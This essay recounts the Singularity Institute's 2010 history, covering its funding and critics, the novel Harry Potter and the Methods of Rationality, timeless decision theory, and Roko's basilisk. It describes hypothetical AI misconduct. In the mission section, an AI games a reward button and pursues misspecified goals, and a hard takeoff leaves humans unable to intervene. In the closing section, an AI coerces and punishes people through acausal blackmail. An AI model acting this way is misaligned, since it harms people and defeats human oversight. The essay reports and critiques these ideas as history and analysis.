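# The Singularity Institute in 2010: Timeless Decision Theory, HPMOR and Roko's basilisk

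## The institute in 2010 and the start of Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded it in 2000. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. In 2010 it ran on about half a million dollars a year and had little standing among AI researchers.

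Much of what people now associate with the institute dates from 2010. That year Yudkowsky began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan novel, wrote up timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, and deleted a forum post that later became famous as Roko's basilisk. The institute also held its annual Singularity Summit in San Francisco, and its researchers gave papers at a conference in Munich.

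### The mission

The institute argued that an intelligence explosion is possible and would be dangerous by default. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that capability rises very fast. Once a program is as good at AI research as the people who wrote it, it can write a better successor, which can write a better one still, and humans may have little time to correct an early mistake. If the builders don't know how to give the system the right goals, it will probably end up with wrong ones even if they mean well, and by then it will be too capable to stop. So the institute wanted researchers to solve the goal problem before anyone built such a machine. It used the term Friendly AI for a superintelligent AI that reliably acts for human benefit.

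*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives two examples of AI goals going wrong. Programmers might train an AI to make humans smile and get a system that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. If they instead gave it a reward button for users to press when pleased, it might fill the solar system with hardware for storing an ever larger reward number. In both cases the AI achieves its goal, but that goal does not match what the programmers meant.

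Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the AI's goal, and he introduced it with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose with that knowledge. CEV extends this idea to all of humanity and to much more than missing facts. The AI should work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we want to be, and it should act where those wishes agree.

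He added rules for hard cases. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, so CEV is not a majority vote. The AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, a young Friendly AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

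CEV describes a target but no method for reaching it, so it gives an engineer almost nothing to build. Yudkowsky called the step from Fred's brain to Fred's volition "something complicated", and he was open about how much that left out. He compared arguing over an AI's goal before solving the technical problems to planning the victory party before the revolution.

### People and money

Apart from the Summit, the institute's main public outlet was LessWrong, a community blog on rationality, AI and decision theory that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its core was the Sequences, a large collection of his essays on clear thinking, many of them first posted on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. According to *2011 Survey Results*, the 1,090 people who filled in the site's questionnaire had a mean age of 27, 89% were men, and about a third were computer scientists.

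In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff and published his notes, which give the best picture of who did what. Michael Vassar, the president, earned $60,000 and was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 and was turning the Sequences into two books. Anna Salamon earned $36,000 and was working with Carl Shulman to get the group's ideas into academic journals. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, earned about $50,000. Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk were preparing work for a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person.

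The staff said their main research question was how a system could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. In 2004, Yudkowsky had called this problem relatively straightforward in theory.

Jasen Murray ran the Visiting Fellows programme, which the institute had started in 2009. Fellows lived and worked with the staff for a few months, most of them unpaid apart from room and board. The programme cost about $15,000 a month, and the staff said it had almost paid for itself in donations. In early 2011 the fellows were working on models of friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Murray said the programme would end that March and a "Rationality Bootcamp" would follow in the summer.

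The institute spent around $500,000 a year, roughly $400,000 of it on the four salaries and the Fellows programme. Its income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half. These were rough figures from a conversation, though Willey later gave Karnofsky an exact figure of $631,794 for gross receipts in 2009.

*SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, found that it depended heavily on a few large donors. The reviewer had expected a broad base of small ones. The institute had run a surplus in every year but 2008, but it reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, and its reserves would not have covered a year of operation. The reviewer still thought the money was well spent and decided to donate.

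Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was becoming the institute's second major backer. In December 2010 he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match other people's gifts to the institute up to a total of $125,000. The staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found nobody.

### Two critics

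GiveWell's readers had been asking about the institute for some time. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), posted on 29 June, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He also wrote that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

Paul Crowley challenged that verdict in the comments. He asked whether even a small cut in the risk of human extinction would beat the best conventional charity, at least for anyone who cares about total welfare. Karnofsky agreed that, taken literally, it would. But he did not believe that any of the projects he had heard about would produce such a cut, and he worried about "Pascal's mugging", in which someone tells you a story with a tiny and unmeasurable chance of a gigantic payoff, and the size of the payoff seems to oblige you to hand over your money.

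Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student, replied with a comparison to voting. A voter in an American swing state has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would save 70 million lives in expectation, counting only people already alive. An effort with a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that reduction therefore lowers the risk by one in a billion, which is worth about seven lives. Beckstead asked why such an effort should count as a mugging when voting doesn't.

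Karnofsky replied that small probabilities did not bother him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the estimate. But he had no estimate of the institute's chance of success, and could not comfortably place it above any threshold. Beckstead answered that you can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some floor, say one in a million.

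I think Beckstead was right about small probabilities in general, but his floor applied most clearly to the risks themselves. Karnofsky doubted whether this particular group could reduce those risks, and only evidence about the group could settle that.

 At the February interview he asked for some: publications, patents, commercial products, anything "impressive" that many people try and few manage.

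The staff accepted part of this. They were already trying to publish in journals, and they cited Thiel and Tallinn as serious endorsements. They said they had fewer visible results because they had changed direction, as when Yudkowsky dropped a programming language called Flare after deciding it was the wrong problem. They also rejected Pascal's mugging as a reason to fund them. They disagreed with Karnofsky about patents and products, because general insights into AGI could help someone build the unfriendly kind first. He suggested harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. The staff's worry was coherent, but when a group withholds its best work, outsiders can't tell whether it has any.

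Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, criticized the institute while he was one of its advisers. He had also held the title of Director of Research there, and the institute had helped fund his OpenCog project in 2008. In October 2010 he blogged about his own AI work, and commenters influenced by the institute told him he was going to kill everybody. One compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. He responded on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

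The Scary Idea, as Goertzel defined it, is that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he had not found a clear argument for this claim anywhere. So he put one together himself, from four premises he kept hearing:

- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
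- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having no respect for ours.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" (a sudden intelligence explosion) is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design will very likely produce an AI that doesn't respect our right to exist.

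Goertzel granted that the conclusion made sense if you accepted the premises. He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible, though he could have challenged it more strongly, since engineers do not pick minds at random. He thought human value was robust because it has changed constantly through history and survived. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but only after a system had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He said nobody could yet estimate the odds of different outcomes of a takeoff from an apparently friendly AI.

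He also doubted that provable safety was feasible, because a proof about a real machine depends on our current physics, which may change, and because nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. He thought CEV was great science fiction but hopelessly impractical. He proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, studying how they behave, and then deciding whether to go on or pause.

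Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was fair in 2010. The argument's parts were scattered over hundreds of blog posts, and the Munich papers were an early attempt to put some of them into academic form. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Goertzel had listed among the people who did not accept the Scary Idea, published a book-length case, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. AI companies have since taken something like Goertzel's route, building systems without any proof of safety and studying them afterwards. The early systems did not suddenly become far more capable, which supports his expectation of a gradual path. But this is little evidence about systems that are better than people at AI research, which were the institute's concern all along.

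### The novel

By the time of Karnofsky's interview, Yudkowsky had been publishing Harry Potter fan fiction for a year. Fandom's reader-written guide, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, dates the first chapter to 28 February 2010, on FanFiction.Net, and the 122nd and last to 14 March 2015. Yudkowsky signed the story "Less Wrong", and it runs to more than 660,000 words. It quickly found an audience on LessWrong. In the discussion archived with *Methods of Rationality (Fanfiction)*, a reader quibbled over the wording of the site's wiki entry on 11 May 2010.

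In J. K. Rowling's books, the orphaned Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who despise him. In Yudkowsky's version, the aunt has married an Oxford professor of biochemistry, and Harry has read through the family's science books by the age of eleven. He arrives at the school of magic determined to run experiments on magic. *Methods of Rationality (Fanfiction)* gives him the reasoning skill of Yudkowsky at about eighteen, "massively flawed but still pretty darned impressive".

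Yudkowsky made the teaching in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* explicit, naming early chapters after terms from psychology such as "The Fundamental Attribution Error", "The Planning Fallacy" and "Positive Bias". Chapter 8, "Positive Bias", turns its term into a scene. Harry meets Hermione Granger and sets her a puzzle. He has a rule in mind about triplets of numbers, and 2-4-6 fits it. She can propose other triplets, and he will answer yes or no. In the book's analogy, Harry plays Nature, the rule is one of Nature's laws, and Hermione is the scientist.

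The excerpt in *positive bias* (2014) begins near the end of Harry's test of Hermione. She tries 2-5-8 and then 10-20-30, gets a yes to both, and announces that the numbers must go up by the same amount each time. Then she unfolds the paper with the answer, which is three real numbers in increasing order. She feels cheated, but she can't think of any wrong answer Harry gave her.

An observation favours one theory over another only if the two theories give it different chances of happening. Hermione's 10-20-30 is certain to get a yes whether the rule is "equal steps upward" or "any increasing order", so the answer couldn't show her which is true. A triplet like 1-2-10 would have, because "equal steps" predicts a no. Harry calls her habit of trying only examples that her theory says will pass "positive bias". She deserves more credit than he gives her, though, because her 2-5-8 properly tested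 and disproved an earlier guess, that the numbers rise by two, even though she didn't test the next guess the same way.

The puzzle comes from the psychologist Peter Wason, and Yudkowsky had already used it in his essay *Positive Bias*, where a student tries 4-6-2, 4-6-8 and 10-12-14 and then commits to a rule. Neither the essay nor the story makes much of the fact that a test you expect to pass can still expose a wrong guess if the real rule is narrower than the guess. If the real rule had been equal steps between even numbers, for example, 1-2-3 would have exposed Hermione's mistake, because she expected it to pass. A LessWrong post, *A simpler way to think about positive test bias*, describes the error more exactly as a preference for theories that are too strong, meaning too restrictive, and recommends asking how your theory might be too strong.

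Readers have argued about Harry from the start. The hosts of a read-along podcast, We Want MoR (2019), called him a "pretentious prick" in this chapter and wondered whether they were supposed to like him. Yudkowsky warns in his opening note that not everything the hero does is a lesson in wisdom, but a scene in which Harry is right and Hermione is humbled makes the warning easy to forget. The pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1, in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, gave the book 1.5 stars out of 5 but admitted that some of its reworkings of Rowling's world were clever. The legal scholar William Baude, writing in the *Washington Post* in 2015, called it one of his favourite books of the millennium.

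More recent critics tend to read the novel for what it shows about the movement around it, rather than for its prose. Anthea, in *A Podcast of Very Low Probability*, introduces it as the fan fiction "that created the modern world". Her reading list for the episode includes a podcast series on the Zizians, a fringe rationalist group that investigators have linked to several killings.

Yudkowsky told *Vice* in 2015 that he had been reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction when the plot of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* came to him. He said he could only supply strategic reasons afterwards, which were that the setting suits a curious hero and that many potential readers already know it. He did use the book to teach the skills he promoted on LessWrong, and later to ask for donations to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that taught courses based on his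 work. In his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*, James Miller, an economist who had given money to the institute, called the novel an "excellent marketing strategy" for Yudkowsky's views on AI. He also called the strategy "profoundly arrogant" because it assumed that people who became more rational would come to agree with Yudkowsky.

LessWrong's surveys partly show how well the novel worked as marketing. In *2011 Survey Results*, 196 of the 1,090 respondents (18%) said it had led them to the site. Another 302 had been around since the *Overcoming Bias* days, so the novel accounts for a quarter of everyone who came later. More people (259) came through blogs, but no single blog came close to the novel. The most successful one accounted for 18 of the 134 people who named theirs. Another 121 people came through friends. The novel's share grew to 22.1% in 2012 (262 of about 1,200 respondents) and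 24.4% in 2013 (400 of 1,636). One reader's analysis of the 2011 data found that the novel had brought in 33% of the women and 17% of the men, although the sample included only 92 women, so the 33% represents about thirty people.

These figures come from volunteers on LessWrong describing how they found the site. They leave out anyone who read the novel but never visited LessWrong, or visited and left, so they don't show what fraction of readers the book won over. Some of the 196 might have found the site anyway, but the book plainly brought new readers to LessWrong.

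Only 180 people (16.5%) in the 2011 survey picked unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most, slightly fewer than picked an engineered pandemic. The choice was more common among people with stronger ties to LessWrong, which could mean that the site persuaded them or that people who already agreed were more likely to stay. Of the 961 people who answered the 2012 survey's question about yearly donations to the institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, at least three quarters had given nothing.

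## Yudkowsky's paper on Timeless Decision Theory

Decision theory is the study of what makes one choice better than another, given what you believe and want. The Singularity Institute came to it through its work on AI that rewrites its own code. Such a system can rewrite the rule it uses to make choices, and it will do so if it predicts that another rule would serve its goal better. The institute wanted a rule that an AI would have no reason to replace.

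Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who joined the institute later, gave a broader reason in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). They argued that tests can't cover every situation a very capable system will meet, so its designers need to understand why its choices should be good ones. They cited a program that was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up the oscillations of nearby computers. The argument fits today's AI systems less well, because they pick up their ways of choosing from training and nobody writes a decision rule into them. A theory of ideal choice might still help us work out what to check for.

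By 2009 Yudkowsky had a theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), but hadn't published it. He told LessWrong's readers that explaining it would take a long series of posts, and that this wasn't his highest priority unless someone let him write it as a PhD thesis. Readers were already discussing TDT from hints. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular on the site, saw "little hope" of publication any time soon, so he proposed his own alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). On 19 August Yudkowsky responded with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which a well-read person could rebuild the theory. The full version, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), runs to more than a hundred pages. Yudkowsky addressed it to professional decision theorists, but the institute issued it as its own report and no journal published it.

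### Two rules and two puzzles

"Timeless Decision Theory" starts from a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already studied you, prepared the boxes and gone away. If it expected you to take only the closed box, it put the million in, and if it expected you to take both, it left the closed box empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

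Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act you would be most glad to learn you had chosen. If you learn that you took one box, you have a 99% chance of the million, worth $990,000 on average. If you learn that you took both, you have a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, worth $11,000 on average. So an EDT agent takes one box. With these prizes, it would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

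Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Your choice can't change what is already in the box. If the chance that it is full is p, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. A CDT agent therefore takes both, and nearly always leaves with $1,000.

A Newcomblike problem, named after Newcomb's Problem, is a decision in which something you can't causally affect, such as a past prediction, is correlated with your choice. Yudkowsky uses chewing gum to illustrate another Newcomblike problem, in which EDT seems to give bad advice. People who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, but a second study attributes this to a gene that makes people prone to abscesses and also makes them want gum. Chewing gum lowers the death rate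 whether or not people have the gene. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%.

The report doesn't give the share of chewers who carry the gene, so suppose that 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers do. About 85% of chewers then die, compared with about 15% of non-chewers. For an EDT agent that doesn't know its own genes, learning that it had avoided gum would be much better news, so it avoids gum and gives up the protection. A CDT agent chews because it reasons that it either has the gene or doesn't, and chewing cuts its risk by 10 percentage points if it does and 3 if it doesn't.

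EDT has a well-known defense here, called the "tickle defense". If the gene works by giving you a craving, you can notice the craving before you decide, and your decision then gives you no further evidence about your genes, so an EDT agent could chew. But the philosophers who developed this defense believe that the same reasoning leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem, so it doesn't give both the answers Yudkowsky wanted.

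Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit an EDT agent. A trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the AI perfectly, sends it a demand for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't. Once the demand arrives, paying is good news because it means there is no scandal, so the EDT agent pays. It will face this demand 99.6% of the time, and its expected loss is about $100.2 million. An agent that always refuses loses $0.6 million on average, all from the scandal itself.

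### The extra node

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's rule that you should choose as though you control the output of the abstract computation you are running. He built it by adding to computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

Yudkowsky begins with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both. You haven't done the sum, but someone reliable tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. In an ordinary causal diagram, once you know the complete starting state of two separate machines, any remaining uncertainty about one must be independent of the other. That would give a 25% chance that both screens show 669,186. The correct figure is 50%, because the screens will match. You are uncertain about a fact of arithmetic that both machines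 depend on, so Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the calculation, with an arrow to each screen.

Then he treats the agent's own decision in the same way. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the causal diagram of the situation, with a node for the output of the computation that you are now running.
2. Connect that node to every place where something runs the computation or predicts its result.
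3. Set the node to each possible output in turn, and work out what would follow everywhere downstream.
4. Choose the output with the highest expected utility.

The three theories share one formula, a sum over outcomes of how good each outcome is times how probable it is, and they differ only in the probability:

- EDT uses P(outcome | I do A), the chance of the outcome given the news that I do A.
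- CDT uses P(outcome | do(A)), where "do" means reaching into the diagram and setting my physical act to A while cutting the arrows that lead into it.
- TDT uses P(outcome | do(my computation outputs A)), which makes the same kind of cut one level up, at the new node.

To apply this to Newcomb's Problem, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person running as software. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m. and runs the copy to see what it picks, and Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. Andy and the copy run the same computation. If its output is set to "one box", the copy takes one box, the predictor fills the box, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If it is set to "both", Andy gets only $1,000, so he takes one box. A CDT agent would compare its options by imagining that it chooses one way while its exact copy chooses the other, which is impossible because the same computation can't give two different outputs.

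In the gum case, by contrast, TDT recommends chewing, because no arrow runs from the computation to the gene. Setting the output to "chew" leaves your genes alone and lowers your risk. Yudkowsky also considers a harder version in which the gene determines which decision procedure a person runs, so that everyone with the gene reasons alike and chews. Even then, if their shared computation output "don't chew", all of them would avoid gum, avoiding it would no longer be a sign of good genes, and more of them would die. He also argues that the puzzle couldn't last in a world of CDT agents, because everyone who read the second study would chew, and the link between gum and the gene would vanish among them.

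The most important case for cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. Yudkowsky promises cooperation in this case in the report's abstract, and Soares and Fallenstein work through it in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Two identical programs each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A CDT agent gives its twin some fixed chance p of cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2p and defection 2p + 1, so it defects, its twin does too, and both get 1. If the agent's model instead includes a node for the shared program, each copy can only get 2 if the output is "cooperate" or 1 if it is "defect", so both cooperate purely out of self-interest.

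The other player doesn't have to be a perfect copy. If it matches your choice 90% of the time because it is running or modelling your reasoning, cooperating is worth 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only when the choices match more than 75% of the time. Against a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with yours, a TDT agent defects like anyone else.

### Would other agents switch?

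A defender of CDT can accept all of this and still take both boxes. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper wrote in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards irrational people, irrational people will get rich. On this view, the one-boxer's million is not evidence that the one-boxer chose well.

Yudkowsky responds by asking what a CDT agent would do if it could edit itself before the predictor looked. If it leaves its code alone, it gets an empty box and $1,000. If it adds the instruction "in Newcomb's Problem, take one box", this causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. By the agent's own causal standard, the edit is worth $999,000, so it makes the edit. Yudkowsky calls a decision theory like CDT reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an agent who uses it wishes it used a different one.

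EDT fails the same test in a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. A trial gives you one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it will later receive $1,000,000. The other creates a desire for vanilla and brings no prize. You then pick an ice cream, and eating vanilla earns you $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who picked each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking the soda, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it picks chocolate. If it has to commit before the sodas are handed out, its choice is no longer evidence about which soda it will get. Vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so it commits to vanilla. Yudkowsky tried both this puzzle and Newcomb's Problem on four friends who hadn't heard of the latter. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla.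 Neither EDT nor CDT produces the combination of one box and vanilla that those three chose. The sample is small, but it shows that the combination isn't strange to people.

Yudkowsky saw that the self-editing test needs a restriction, because without one it would count irrational ways of choosing as rational. Suppose that a superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, and that it can read your thoughts to make sure. Any sensible agent would rewrite itself to choose alphabetically. That doesn't make choosing alphabetically rational, since the superintelligence is rewarding a way of thinking rather than a choice.

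So he limits the claim to "decision-determined" problems, in which your payoff depends only on what you choose, or would choose, not on how you decide. Newcomb's Problem qualifies if the predictor cares only about which boxes you will take. Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, because his predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who decides by flipping a coin. CDT is the best possible rule for a narrower class of problems, where nothing responds to your choice until you have made it.

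Yudkowsky's best example of why the wider class matters comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in a desert, and a selfish driver will rescue you only if he expects you to pay him $100 once you reach town. If you are a CDT agent with no reputation to protect, you will have no reason to pay by then, so the driver reads this in your face and leaves. Real drivers can read faces a little, and Yudkowsky argues that even a slight ability to predict you is enough to make CDT's calculations slightly wrong.

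The argument gives good reason to think a CDT agent would abandon CDT, but it doesn't show that the agent would adopt TDT. The edit helps only by causing later predictions to change, so a CDT agent has no reason to start taking one box from a predictor who scanned it yesterday. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky himself described the result of the rewrite as "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT". A committed two-boxer can also accept the whole argument and still take both boxes. The philosopher James Joyce has his two-boxer, Rachel, admit that she wishes she were the type who gets the million. She still says that, being who she is and with the boxes already filled, she would be silly to turn down $1,000.

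Someone designing an AI, though, does choose beforehand how it will make decisions. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a program written to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy shouldn't follow CDT, and an engineer who believes in CDT would agree.

### Where the theory breaks

The third step of the procedure, working out what would follow from each possible output, raises the hardest problem. A deterministic program has only one output on a given input, so asking what would happen if it had another means asking what would follow from something logically impossible. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Philosophers call such questions counterpossibles. Yudkowsky argued that an agent may consider these impossible worlds as long as it doesn't yet know which of them are impossible, but he gave no method for working out what they contain. He granted that causal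 diagrams are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics. He also postponed the formal algorithm to take some extra steps, and the paper ends without one.

Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory formal method, and their two attempts show why. One uses Yudkowsky's diagram, which requires the agent to recognise its own algorithm wherever it appears, even in another programming language or in scrambled code. The agent must also know how a change in one algorithm's output bears on another that is merely similar. People settle these questions by looking at the story and drawing the arrows that seem right, so they do much of the reasoning themselves before they apply the theory.

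The other attempt uses no diagram. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a proof that "if the program outputs A, this outcome follows". It handles cooperation between copies correctly. But suppose you use it to advise a program that always outputs "Low", where "High" would earn 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. Because the program provably doesn't output "Medium", any claim about what follows if it does can be proved, including "if it outputs Medium, it earns 3". The procedure may then recommend "Medium" when "High" is better. A technical argument rules this out when the procedure is reasoning about itself, but Soares and Fallenstein still found the failure troubling.

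TDT also fails a test much like the one Yudkowsky used against CDT. In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle due to Vladimir Nesov, an honest predictor flips a fair coin. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on heads. On heads, it asks you for the $100. Before the flip, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average. But once the coin has come up heads, a TDT agent updates on that result and refuses, because paying would only lose it $100. Yudkowsky agreed in 2009 that an agent who expected such offers would rewrite itself to pay, and said that he had no general theory under which an agent would pay.

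The definition of "decision-determined" seems to leave room for this. It allows a problem to depend only on choices that the agent actually faces at some point, and if the coin lands tails, nobody ever asks the agent for the $100. That keeps the report's claim consistent, but it leaves out a case where the same wish to be a different agent arises.

Dai's alternative handles it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he treats the world as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure, perhaps in many places. The agent chooses whichever response to its input would make the whole program turn out best, still counting possibilities that its observations seem to exclude. In the mugging, it counts both sides of the coin at their original odds, so it pays. This became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). It relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to determine how the agent's output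 bears on everything else, so it has the same gap as TDT, as Dai openly acknowledged. Yudkowsky accepted that Dai and Nesov might have solved one of his open problems.

A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* found a case in which TDT does worse than CDT. You submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against programs that run TDT. They can read your program's code, but they can't tell whether they are facing it or each other. Each player scores 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector scores 6. The TDT programs do best by cooperating even if you submit a CDT program, since half the time they are facing one another. Your CDT program defects and scores 6, while a TDT program would have scored 5. Yudkowsky replied that the example falls outside his class of problems, because the other players respond to how your program decides. He added that they might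 defect to punish you for submitting CDT, and that he didn't know who "acts first" when agents merely predict each other. That open question also makes it unclear whether a TDT agent would give in to acausal blackmail.

### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares merged the two lines of work in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. FDT keeps TDT's node and, like UDT, doesn't discard possibilities because of what the agent has observed. An FDT agent therefore pays the driver in Parfit's desert even after reaching town. Yudkowsky and Soares still had no general account of counterpossibles.

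The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, which rejected it, and he published his criticisms in 2018. In one of his cases, you are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable. Your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having the child, you would probably not exist, so under FDT you should have the child and be miserable. Schwarz finds this absurd, since you plainly do exist. He also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. He argues that they get into better situations, but that an agent already in a given situation often does better by following CDT.

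William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar point in a 2019 LessWrong essay. In his example, you must take one of two boxes. The right one costs $100. The left one is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to go right. Under FDT, you should still take the left box and burn. Its defenders reply that people who would go left almost never see a bomb, and save $100 every other time. They argue that if you could choose your policy before the prediction, you would accept that risk, since people accept far larger ones whenever they cross a road to save money. MacAskill answers that you aren't choosing a policy, because you are deciding with the bomb already in front of you.

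This is the same disagreement as Rachel's with the one-boxer, but with more at stake, and comparing winnings can't settle it because the two sides disagree about when to start counting. MacAskill's other objections are stronger. A predictor might judge you from your past behaviour without running anything like your reasoning, and then FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. So a small change in the predictor's method can reverse the advice even when its accuracy stays the same. He also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system is computing. Whether a calculator that uses the minus sign to mean plus is doing the same sum as an ordinary one depends on how you read its screen. Defenders can reply that people judge such similarities well enough in practice, but an AI would need the judgement spelled out. Soares and Fallenstein had already met this obstacle with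 their diagrams.

In 2020 *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals, published a defence of FDT by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. But FDT remains a minority view, and most of the detailed argument about it has taken place on blogs and LessWrong. Philosophers also remain divided on Newcomb's Problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of those who answered favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Dai, whose theory improved on Yudkowsky's, still regards the matter as open. In November 2025 he posted a list of problems that he had spent years trying to get others to see, with a link to *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

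## Roko's basilisk: the argument, the deletion and the spread

More people have probably heard of timeless decision theory through Roko's basilisk than through Yudkowsky's paper. On 23 July 2010 Roko Mijic, a prolific LessWrong contributor and an intern at the institute, published a post that used this kind of reasoning to raise a problem with the institute's plan for a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for five years.

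The post was about acausal blackmail, a threat meant to influence someone who predicts the threatener but has no causal contact with it. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the sceptics' site RationalWiki, the researcher Stuart Armstrong had already written about the idea on LessWrong in March, after Yudkowsky described it at one of the institute's workshops.

### The argument

The day before, Roko had posted about people who give heavily to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. They felt guilty about neglecting their families, and some had partners who threatened to leave them over the money. In the new post he suggested that a well-meaning AI might make things much worse for these donors. His reasoning went roughly like this:

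1. A superintelligent AI acting on CEV, humanity's informed wishes, would want to have existed sooner, because people die every day whom it could have saved.
2. It would have existed sooner if people who knew about existential risk had given more money.
3. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing those who knew and didn't give all their disposable income.
4. People who can predict this policy have a reason to pay, even though the AI doesn't exist yet and can't send them a message.
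5. An AI that chooses as TDT recommends, as though it controls accurate predictions of its choice, would count those payments as a benefit of the policy. So it has a reason to follow through.

If Roko's argument worked, reading his post could put you in danger. People who had never thought about the idea would be safe, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. Roko pictured a future of plenty for them and "a living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of the donors. A commenter compared the post to the "basilisk" in a David Langford story, an image that kills anyone who sees it, and by early 2011 people were calling the argument Roko's basilisk.

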